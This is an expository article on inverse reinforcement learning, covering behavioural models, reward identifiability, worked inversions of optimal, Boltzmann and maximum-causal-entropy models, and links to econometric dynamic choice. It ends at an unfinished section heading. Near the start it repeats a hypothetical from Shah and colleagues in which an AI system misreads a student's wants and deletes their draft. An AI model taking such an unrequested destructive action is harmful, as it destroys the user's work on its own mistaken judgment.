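# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour and a behavioural model

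## Rewards, policies and behavioural models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from how it acts. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives numerical scores to what happens, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator (a person, an animal or another program) and looks for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's wants lead to its actions. Observers who assume different models can infer opposite wants from the same actions.

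*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. What an observer infers about the student's wants depends on how the observer assumes people behave. An observer who assumes that people act roughly as they want has to conclude that the student chose to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. One who assumes that students underestimate how long papers take would infer that the student wanted to finish earlier, while one who assumes they overestimate it would infer that the student wanted to finish even later. An observer who thinks that people give too much weight to the short term might decide that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that acts on this last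 inference and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

All these observers saw the same month of work. Most readers will assume that it reflects an underestimate of the time needed, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and will hardly notice they are assuming anything, but a program must be given that assumption explicitly.

### The decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). This is a world that moves from state to state in steps, where the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an MDP has these parts:

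- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $\tau$, the chances of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives a number to each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

For the student, a state might consist of the date and the number of finished pages. The actions are writing and doing something else, and $\tau$ gives the probabilities that a day of writing produces three pages, one page or none. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. It covers every state, including those the agent never reaches, so the student's policy includes what they would have done if the first week had gone well.

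One run through the process is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible, the Q-function satisfies an equation that refers back to itself, the Bellman equation:

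$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in S} \tau(s' \mid s,a) \Bigl( R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{b \in A} Q^*(s',b) \Bigr).$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The equation has exactly one solution. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example. A person can buy a gym membership, with reward −1, or go home, with reward 0. After buying, they can still go home, with reward 0, or they can exercise, with reward −16. Exercising leads to benefits with reward 30 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to someone with a membership, and buying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. Both values are higher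 than the 0 for going home, so the optimal policy is to buy and then exercise.

### From rewards to policies and back

A behavioural model is a function $f$ from reward functions to policies: $f(R)$ is the policy that an agent with reward function $R$ would follow. One of many such models is that the agent follows an optimal policy, with a rule for breaking ties. In the gym example, the person might instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+t)$. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Somebody who does not foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never uses it, despite having the same rewards as the person who exercised.

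Papers differ in which inputs they use to determine the policy. Shah and colleagues describe a planner, which takes a description of the world and a reward function and returns a policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a function of the discount factor, the reward function and the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate include the transition probabilities and discounting in the behavioural model $f$, which leaves the reward function as the only input. The last convention is the most convenient here because it puts every assumption other than the reward in one place. An observer who has the wrong discount factor therefore has the wrong behavioural model, as does one who wrongly assumes that the student knows how fast they write. Economists use the term rational expectations for the assumption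 that people's beliefs match the real probabilities.

The inference problem now takes one line. The demonstrator has a true reward function $R^*$, and some real process $g$ turns it into the policy $g(R^*)$. The observer sees that policy, assumes a behavioural model $f$, and looks for a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The behavioural model is misspecified when $f$ differs from $g$.

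Suppose an observer watches the person who buys the membership and goes home, and assumes the person is an optimal agent with an ordinary discount factor. If going home is worth 0, such an agent would never pay for a membership it was not going to use. So the observer has to infer that buying a membership costs the person nothing or is enjoyable in itself, and also that the benefits of exercise are not worth the effort. This $R_h$ reproduces the policy perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the fit that it is wrong.

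Even a correct model may not determine the reward. If $f$ maps several reward functions to the same policy, the observer can narrow $R^*$ down only to that set, and the reward is said to be partially identified. If the model is misspecified, there may be no solution at all. For example, no $R_h$ fits if the model allows only one action per state but the demonstrator's actions in a state vary. Skalse and Abate therefore count a model as robust to a given misspecification only if it can account for every policy the real process might produce, and if each $R_h$ that fits is close enough to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand. By that standard, some misspecification is harmless. They do not expect anyone to eliminate it entirely, because that would require a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour, which would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

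### Whole policies and samples of actions

The equation above assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy. In practice, the observer has only a record of some states and actions, with no data from states the demonstrator did not visit. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) give two algorithms that require the whole policy and a third that works from a finite set of trajectories, which they call the more realistic case.

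Theorists assume that the whole policy is known, which is unrealistic but useful. Knowing the whole policy amounts to having unlimited data, so no algorithm could remove the remaining ambiguity about the reward by using more observations of the same kind. With a finite sample, it would be hard to tell this ambiguity from ordinary noise.

In practice, observers usually bridge the gap with a likelihood. For a candidate reward function $R$, they compute the policy $\pi_R = f(R)$ and multiply together the probabilities it gives to the recorded actions,

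$$\prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and then prefer reward functions that make this product large. The method needs a behavioural model with some randomness in it. If the model permits one action per state, a single departure from that action makes the product zero, and two people who choose differently in the same state become impossible to explain. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' remedy, which is to suppose that each person also responds to things the researcher cannot see. Choices that are deliberate from the inside then look random from the outside.

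Methods that infer rewards from a finite sample of behaviour normally assume that one fixed policy produced it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that they like thrillers best. The user experiences the rewards and improves, but the observer sees only the choices. The observer might assume only that the user has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, with a single state, the observer can then do about as well as the user by always picking the user's latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. For every method, there is some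 user on whom its total error grows in proportion to time. This makes sense, because a user who settles on thrillers reveals that they like thrillers best, but not by how much.

We can infer the sizes of the differences in reward if we make a stronger assumption about the user's behaviour, namely that their choices settle into a known random pattern in which they are more likely, but never certain, to pick better films. How often the user picks the second-best genre then indicates how much worse it is than the best.

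### Imitation and preferences

People use IRL for two purposes with very different requirements. Ramachandran and Amir, who recast IRL as probabilistic inference in 2007, distinguish apprenticeship learning, which aims to acquire an expert's policy, from preference elicitation, which aims to learn the reward for its own sake.

For imitation, a wrong reward function is good enough if it leads to the right behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with an algorithm that may never recover the expert's unknown reward function, but whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's when measured by that function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of each feature then have the same expected return whatever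 the weights are, so the algorithm can match the expert's totals without finding the weights.

Preference elicitation requires the true reward. Somebody who wants to help the student needs to know whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, and imitating the student faithfully would only mean missing the next deadline too. The true reward also matters for predicting behaviour in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour cannot show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on fuel, would make most citizens better off while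 raising more revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied how Danes behave under the existing tax could not have supported that conclusion. However, any error in the estimated preferences carries over into the forecast, including errors that made no difference to behaviour under the existing tax.

Much of the disagreement about how well IRL works arises because writers have different purposes in mind for it. An algorithm can imitate a demonstrator perfectly even when the reward it infers reveals almost nothing about what the demonstrator wants.

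### Origins

Inferring preferences from choices is an older idea than machine learning, and economists call it revealed preference. The version for sequences of decisions has at least two separate origins. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked for all the performance measures under which a given control rule would be optimal, so the answer was a set of measures from the start. He solved this problem for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. In economics, a literature on choices over time, known as dynamic discrete choice, arose in the 1980s. One of its key works dates from 1987, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of them.

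Computer scientists came to the problem later. Stuart Russell posed it in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), whose references include studies of how horses change gait and how bees forage, along with a paper by Rust. Two years later Ng and Russell gave the first formal treatment. They wanted both to find the rewards that natural systems optimise and to let machines acquire skills from experts. They also encountered the ambiguity, which they called degeneracy, and dealt with it by choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. According to Rawat and Rust, the economists and the computer scientists have since converged on nearly the same equations. They still differ over what the randomness in behaviour means and what the inferred reward is for.

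### Writing the model by hand or learning it

In most work, a researcher specifies the behavioural model by hand. In the three most common models, the demonstrator is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or follows the maximum causal entropy model. The last two are versions of optimality with noise. Other researchers have modelled particular human failings, such as hyperbolic discounting, sensitivity to risk and false beliefs about the transition probabilities. A hand-specified model is easy to inspect and needs little data, but it is a guess about psychology, and a bad guess can lead to the wrong reward, as in the example of the student.

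One response is to replace the full behavioural model with a weaker assumption. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not specify how a demonstrator chooses. They assume only an upper limit, $\epsilon$, on how far the demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible. The observer rules out every reward function under which any demonstrator would have exceeded its limit, so more demonstrators can only shrink the set that remains. The true reward stays in this set as long as the limits are correct, but a limit that is too strict can exclude it. Somebody therefore still has to know roughly how well each demonstrator does under a reward function that nobody has seen.

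The other response is to use a learnt behavioural model, which researchers fit to data, usually by training a neural network to predict the demonstrator's actions from a reward function. This would help if, as Shah and colleagues suspect, people have systematic failings that no psychologist has yet described. But the network cannot learn everything from behaviour alone, because a sufficiently odd planner can make any reward function fit any policy. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the observer already knows the reward function in some of the tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the student's case, the observer would either first watch them work on several papers whose intended finishing dates were known, or assume that they plan fairly well.

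## How the standard behavioural models are turned back into rewards

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer has to invert a behavioural model. The method of inversion differs for optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, and the three models can give different rewards for the same behaviour.

A demonstrator starts in state 1 and can stop or go on. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. Going on gives no reward and leads to state 2, where the demonstrator chooses left or right. Either choice gives a reward of $x$ and ends the process. Over many runs, the demonstrator goes on 80% of the time, and in state 2 it chooses left and right equally often. The observer knows that the discount factor is 0.9 and that left and right give the same reward. The only unknown is $x$.

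Observers rarely know any rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate show that without such knowledge, many reward functions fit the same policy under all three models.

### Optimality

An optimal demonstrator cannot gain by departing from its policy $\pi$ for one step and then returning to it:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turned this condition into a set of inequalities on the reward function. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the derivation for rewards that depend on both the state and the action. Let $R_\pi$ be the column of rewards for following the policy in each state, and let $T_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Let $R_a$ and $T_a$ be the same things for taking action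 $a$ in every state. The value of following the policy is today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state, so $V = R_\pi + \gamma T_\pi V$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Putting this into the condition above gives, for every action $a$,

$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma (T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi \ge 0.$$

The observer knows everything in this expression except the rewards, and the expression is linear in them, so linear programming can find a solution quickly. But there are infinitely many solutions. Setting every reward to zero always works, because all policies then earn the same and the observed one is as good as any other. Doubling all the rewards in a nonzero solution gives another solution.

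In Choi and Kim's version of Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among the solutions, the observer maximises

$$\sum_s \sum_{a \ne \pi(s)} \bigl[ Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - Q^\pi(s,a) \bigr] - \lambda \sum_{s,a} |R(s,a)|,$$

subject to the inequalities and to a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward. The first term adds up the margins by which the demonstrator's actions beat the others. The second is a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it favours reward functions that are zero in most places. Ng and Russell's original rule counted only the margin over the closest rival in each state. Choi and Kim found that this worked less well and could fail when several policies are optimal. A tie for best action makes the smallest margin in a state zero, however bad the remaining actions are.

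In the stop-or-go example, stopping is worth 1 and going on is worth $0.9x$. An optimal demonstrator would mix the two only if they were worth exactly the same, so $0.9x = 1$ and $x \approx 1.11$. This calculation doesn't use the 80% figure, so a demonstrator who went on 3% of the time would lead the observer to the same answer. The answer is also fragile, since at $x = 1.12$ the model predicts that the demonstrator will always go on.

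Suppose instead that the demonstrator always went on. The inequalities then require only that $x$ be at least 1.11, so the margin rule is needed to select a value. Left and right yield the same return, so there is no margin in state 2, and the quantity to maximise is $(0.9x - 1) - \lambda(2x + 1)$. This rises with $x$ if $\lambda$ is below 0.45, which makes the answer the upper limit the researcher set on rewards, but if $\lambda$ is above 0.45, the answer drops to 1.11. The demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence about which answer is right. The margin rule is a computational way to get a single answer and isn't based on a psychological claim.

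In Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, the observer writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features and starts with a random policy. A linear program finds weights under which the demonstrator's trajectories earn more than that policy. The observer then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare with the demonstrator, and repeats. The procedure stops when the best new policy earns hardly more than the demonstrator. Because the demonstrator might earn less than some policy on the list, the program counts shortfalls double, a factor that Ng and Russell chose by rule of thumb.

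### Boltzmann rationality

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones, with costly mistakes being rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\alpha Q^*(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_b \exp\bigl(\alpha Q^*(s,b)\bigr)}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Its inverse, $1/\alpha$, is called the temperature. The demonstrator is nearly optimal when the temperature is near zero and chooses almost at random when it is very high.

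To invert the formula, compare two actions in the same state. The denominators cancel, leaving

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \alpha \bigl( Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \bigr).$$

So the frequencies of two actions give the difference in their values. In state 1, the demonstrator goes on four times as often as it stops, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. With a temperature of 1,

$$0.9x - 1 = 1.386, \qquad x = \frac{2.386}{0.9} = 2.65.$$

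This is more than twice the reward inferred under optimality. An observer who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.5 would infer $2.386/0.5 = 4.77$, because a more impatient demonstrator would need a larger reward to go on. Halving the temperature to 0.5 gives $(1 + 0.693)/0.9 = 1.88$, and the inferred reward approaches 1.11 as the temperature falls towards zero. All these versions of the model reproduce the 80% exactly.

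With a small sample, the observed frequencies are themselves uncertain. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior, $P(R)$, which describes which reward functions are plausible before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the probability of the recorded actions:

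$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Ramachandran and Amir assume, as is usual, that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy. They also assume that the demonstrator isn't exploring, since someone who tries a bad option to learn about it would look as if they liked it.

The prior can express background knowledge about the reward. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems in which most states have little reward, and a Beta prior suits those with a few valuable goals and many worthless states. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards.

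Suppose the observer in the stop-or-go example has a Gaussian prior for $x$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the demonstrator goes on in eight of ten visits to state 1, the most probable value of $x$ is 1.64. After a thousand visits with the same proportions, it is 2.63, and the prior has almost no effect. More data therefore corrects for a poor prior, but not for a wrong discount factor or temperature.

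With many states, the observer cannot calculate the whole distribution and draws samples from it instead. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Pick a reward function at random and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, in which one of the rewards is slightly different.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed rewards. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
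4. Move to the proposal if it is more probable than the present reward function. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. The repair step saves most of the computation, because a small change in rewards seldom changes the optimal policy much. The average of the samples is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. An imitator needs only this average, because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, and so the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the average reward function.

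The published formula contains a slip. Ramachandran and Amir gather the denominators of the choice probabilities into one constant, which they ignore on the grounds that it cancels when the sampler compares two reward functions. It does not cancel, because each denominator contains the Q-values of the reward function under consideration. In the stop-or-go example, leaving out the denominators would make the probability of the data grow with $x$ without limit, and with a uniform prior the best estimate would be the largest reward allowed. The figures above include the denominators. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states, relies on the simplified formula.

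Ramachandran and Amir also show that if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The algorithm's penalty on the size of the rewards is the logarithm of that prior. They prefer the average to the most probable reward function because the distribution over reward functions usually has several peaks, and the highest may not be typical of the rest.

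They tested the two methods on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. Some of their simulated demonstrators had stopped learning a little before reaching the optimal policy, while others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, the Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and the policies based on them lost less reward. Neither kind was Boltzmann-rational, so the Bayesian method beat an algorithm that assumes no mistakes even though its own model of the demonstrators was not exactly right.

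### Maximum causal entropy

In the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator chooses noisily in every state but values each action as if it would act perfectly from then on. The maximum causal entropy model removes this inconsistency. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

It starts from Abbeel and Ng's observation that a policy performs as well as the demonstrator's if it has the same expected total of each feature. Usually many policies meet this requirement. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the most random of them, on the principle that a statistical model should commit itself to nothing beyond what the data require. In the discounted form that Rawat and Rust use, the problem is

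$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\!\left[ -\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\!\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \right] = \mu,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\mu$ is the demonstrator's average discounted total of each. The quantity being maximised is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the actions are to somebody who has seen the states so far. The word "causal" matters because an ordinary conditional entropy would also take future states into account, and the demonstrator can't know those when it acts.

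There is no reward function in this problem, but one appears in the solution. The standard method for maximising something under constraints attaches a weight $\theta$ to each constraint, and these weights play the part of rewards, with $R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The policy that solves the problem satisfies three equations:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

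$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr).$$

The first two together are the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. A demonstrator with this policy maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices. The logarithm is always at least as large as the maximum, and the excess reflects this bonus for randomness.

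In state 2 of the example, both actions are worth $x$, so $V = \log(2e^x) = x + 0.693$. The additional 0.693 is the entropy of an even choice between two actions. Going on is therefore worth $0.9(x + 0.693) = 0.9x + 0.624$, while stopping is still worth 1. The frequencies in state 1 then give

$$0.9x + 0.624 - 1 = 1.386, \qquad x = \frac{1.762}{0.9} = 1.96.$$

The observer infers a smaller $x$ than under the Boltzmann model because having a choice in state 2 already explains part of the demonstrator's readiness to go there.

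Most problems are too large to solve like this by hand, and Ziebart and colleagues solve them by repeated adjustment. They show that the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's:

$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \mu - E_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \right].$$

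If the demonstrator collects more of some feature than the model predicts, the observer raises that feature's weight. Each adjustment takes two passes through the decision process. The backward pass works from the end to the beginning, computing the soft values and the policy. The forward pass then uses that policy to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected feature totals.

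In the example, the feature weighted by $x$ counts the actions taken in state 2. The demonstrator takes one in 80% of runs, and it is discounted by 0.9 because it comes one step after the start, so the demonstrator's expected total is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Suppose the observer first guesses that $x = 0$. The backward pass gives state 2 a value of 0.693 and going on a value of 0.624, so the model goes on 41% of the time. The forward pass turns this into an expected total of $0.9 \times 0.407 = 0.37$. The demonstrator's total is higher by 0.35, so the observer raises $x$ and repeats both passes. The totals agree when $x$ reaches 1.96. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, every local optimum is also a global one, so the procedure reliably finds the best weights.

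*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presented an earlier version that maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 algorithm averages the exponentials of future values, while the later one averages the values themselves. The 2008 algorithm therefore overvalues gambles. For example, an equal chance of reaching a state worth 0 or a state worth 4 should be worth 2, but the 2008 algorithm values it at $\log((1 + e^4)/2) = 3.33$.

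Ziebart and colleagues compared their maximum entropy model with the Boltzmann model using an example with three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road until a second junction. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, because it compares only the options at each junction. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. On 7,403 held-out trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the most likely route under the Boltzmann model shared 77.3% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 78.8% under maximum entropy. The gain was statistically significant but not large.

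The comparison with margin methods shows a clearer difference. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter, producing five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. A margin-based method learnt costs from these flights that led to poor flying, because no cost function makes such flights optimal. The controller that was optimal under the costs learnt by maximum causal entropy always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This result depends partly on the set-up, since the true cost was a quadratic function of the quantities the method matched.

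### The same formulas in econometrics

Economists had been using these equations for two decades. In Rust's model, factors the observer cannot see add an amount $\varepsilon(a)$ to the reward $R(s,a)$ for each action. The demonstrator always picks the action with the highest total value, $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$.

Rust assumed that the extra amounts are drawn anew at each step from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. It is used here for mathematical convenience. When each action has its own independent draw with mean zero and scale 1, the expected value of the best option is exactly $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, and the probability that action $a$ is the best is $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. These are the equations of the maximum causal entropy model. The gradient is also the same, so fitting Rust's model by maximum likelihood gives the same $x$ of 1.96.

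This works only if the unseen amounts have a mean of zero. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577, and an observer who used it without adjustment would get $x = 1.38$. The value differs because going on leads to a second decision, which brings more unseen amounts, while stopping does not.

Under Rust's interpretation, the 0.693 in state 2 is the average advantage of being able to pick the better of two options each time. When the demonstrator chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the average unseen benefit of that action is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. In state 1, this is 1.61 for stopping and 0.22 for going on. The demonstrator rarely stops, so it must have an unusually good reason when it does. Adding these benefits to the action values, 1 for stopping and 2.39 for going on, gives 2.61 in both cases.

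Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would value the randomness of their own policy, and prefer to think in terms of unseen benefits. Choice data from this one problem can't show which interpretation is right, but the interpretation affects what an observer should do with the result. For example, closing off the right-hand option in state 2 would remove something worth 0.69 on average to anyone who reaches that state if the demonstrator was choosing for reasons the observer couldn't see, but nothing of value if the demonstrator was choosing at random between identical options.

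Closing an option would also distinguish the Boltzmann model from the other two. The Boltzmann model, with $x = 2.65$, predicts that the demonstrator will still go on 80% of the time. Rust's model and maximum causal entropy, both with $x = 1.96$, predict that this will fall to 68%.

Which prediction is more sensible depends on the options. If left and right are different restaurants, having a choice between them is a reason to go on. If they are two doors to the same restaurant, hardly anybody would care about losing one, and the 0.69 arises only because the researcher listed the doors as separate actions. This is an old problem with logit models such as Rust's, and the maximum causal entropy model has it too.

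The two fields also developed similar algorithms. Rust's method, like the one from Ziebart and colleagues, solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate set of rewards. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this work. They estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and use them to calculate the average unseen benefits. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can then compute the expected future totals once and reuse them for all candidate weights. However, Rawat and Rust note that errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the estimated rewards.

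### Larger problems and unknown transitions

In their basic form, these methods need a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, and most of them have to solve the decision process many times. A robot arm has a continuous range of positions, so its states cannot be listed. Rawat and Rust describe how *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) adapted maximum entropy IRL to such problems. A neural network replaces the weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The robot's policy is improved for only a few steps after each change to the reward, because optimising it fully every time would be far too slow. The trajectories it produces therefore do not quite match the behavioural model, so the method gives more weight to those that the unfinished policy produces too rarely.

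Adversarial methods replace the soft Bellman equation with two models trained against each other. A policy learns to behave like the demonstrator, while a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. When the discriminator can tell them apart, its output indicates how to change the policy. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this scheme for imitation in 2016. Their discriminator doesn't yield a usable reward function, because its output depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state, and therefore on the training environment's transition probabilities.

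*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Justin Fu and colleagues, gives the discriminator a particular internal form. It computes a score for each step,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

and estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

When the policy has become indistinguishable from the demonstrator, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. On its own, this score is nearly useless for describing what the demonstrator wants, since it only records which actions are common. The score has two parts so that $g$ can capture the immediate reward and the shaping term, $h$, can capture the value of being in a better position afterwards.

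In the stop-or-go example, the scores for stopping, going on and choosing in state 2 are the logarithms of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, which are −1.61, −0.22 and −0.69. One way to split them is to set $h$ to zero everywhere and let $g$ equal the scores, but this gives absurd rewards even though it reproduces the behaviour perfectly. To get the right rewards, the observer has to use what it knows. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so $-1.61 = 1 - h(1)$ and $h(1) = 2.61$. Going on gives no reward, so $-0.22 = 0.9h(2) - 2.61$ and $h(2) = 2.65$. The reward in state 2 is then $-0.69 + 2.65 = 1.96$, the same as before.

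Fu and colleagues prove that the split works without any known rewards if each action's outcome is certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the researcher restricts $g$ to depend only on the state too. Under these conditions, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. In one experiment, they inferred a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. The disabled robot learnt to crawl when trained afresh on the inferred reward, whereas the imitation method of Ho and Ermon failed completely.

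Economic choices rarely meet these conditions because the reward usually depends on the action. For example, buying something costs money. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in a study of serial fiction readers, who decide whether to continue to the next chapter. They assumed that quitting has a reward of zero and that nothing comes after it. This known reward serves the same purpose as the payment for stopping in the example, and it allowed them to use a neural network to estimate readers' rewards from the text of the chapters.

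Serial fiction also shows why an observer might want to avoid modelling transition probabilities. A reader's decision depends on what the next chapter might be like, and nobody has a good formula for the probability of one chapter following another. Rawat and Rust describe two recent estimators that use only the recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) start from Hotz and Miller's method, which needs the expected future total of each feature. They estimate these totals by temporal-difference learning. The discounted total from any point should equal the feature's present amount plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next point, so the observer can fit a function that makes this true on average across the recorded steps. The observer then estimates the reward weights from the usual likelihood and corrects for errors in the fitted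 totals. If the observer does know a simple and accurate formula for the transitions, the older methods make better use of the data, but Adusumilli and Eckardt find that this advantage shrinks and then reverses as the formula becomes more complicated.

Kang and colleagues (2025) use two neural networks, one for $Q(s,a)$ and one for the expected value of the next state, and recover the reward by subtracting $\gamma$ times the second from the first. The second network solves a problem with learning from single outcomes. If an action leads to a value of 0 or 4 with equal chance, the correct prediction is 2, but it is off by 2 every time. Minimising the squared error alone would count this unavoidable chance variation as error in the Q-values. The separate estimate of the average allows the method to subtract the part of the error that is due to chance. Kang and colleagues prove that their procedure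 converges on the right answer as the data and computing time grow, if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true functions and the observer knows the reward for one action in every state.

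## Theory: how much of a reward a policy reveals when the behavioural model is right

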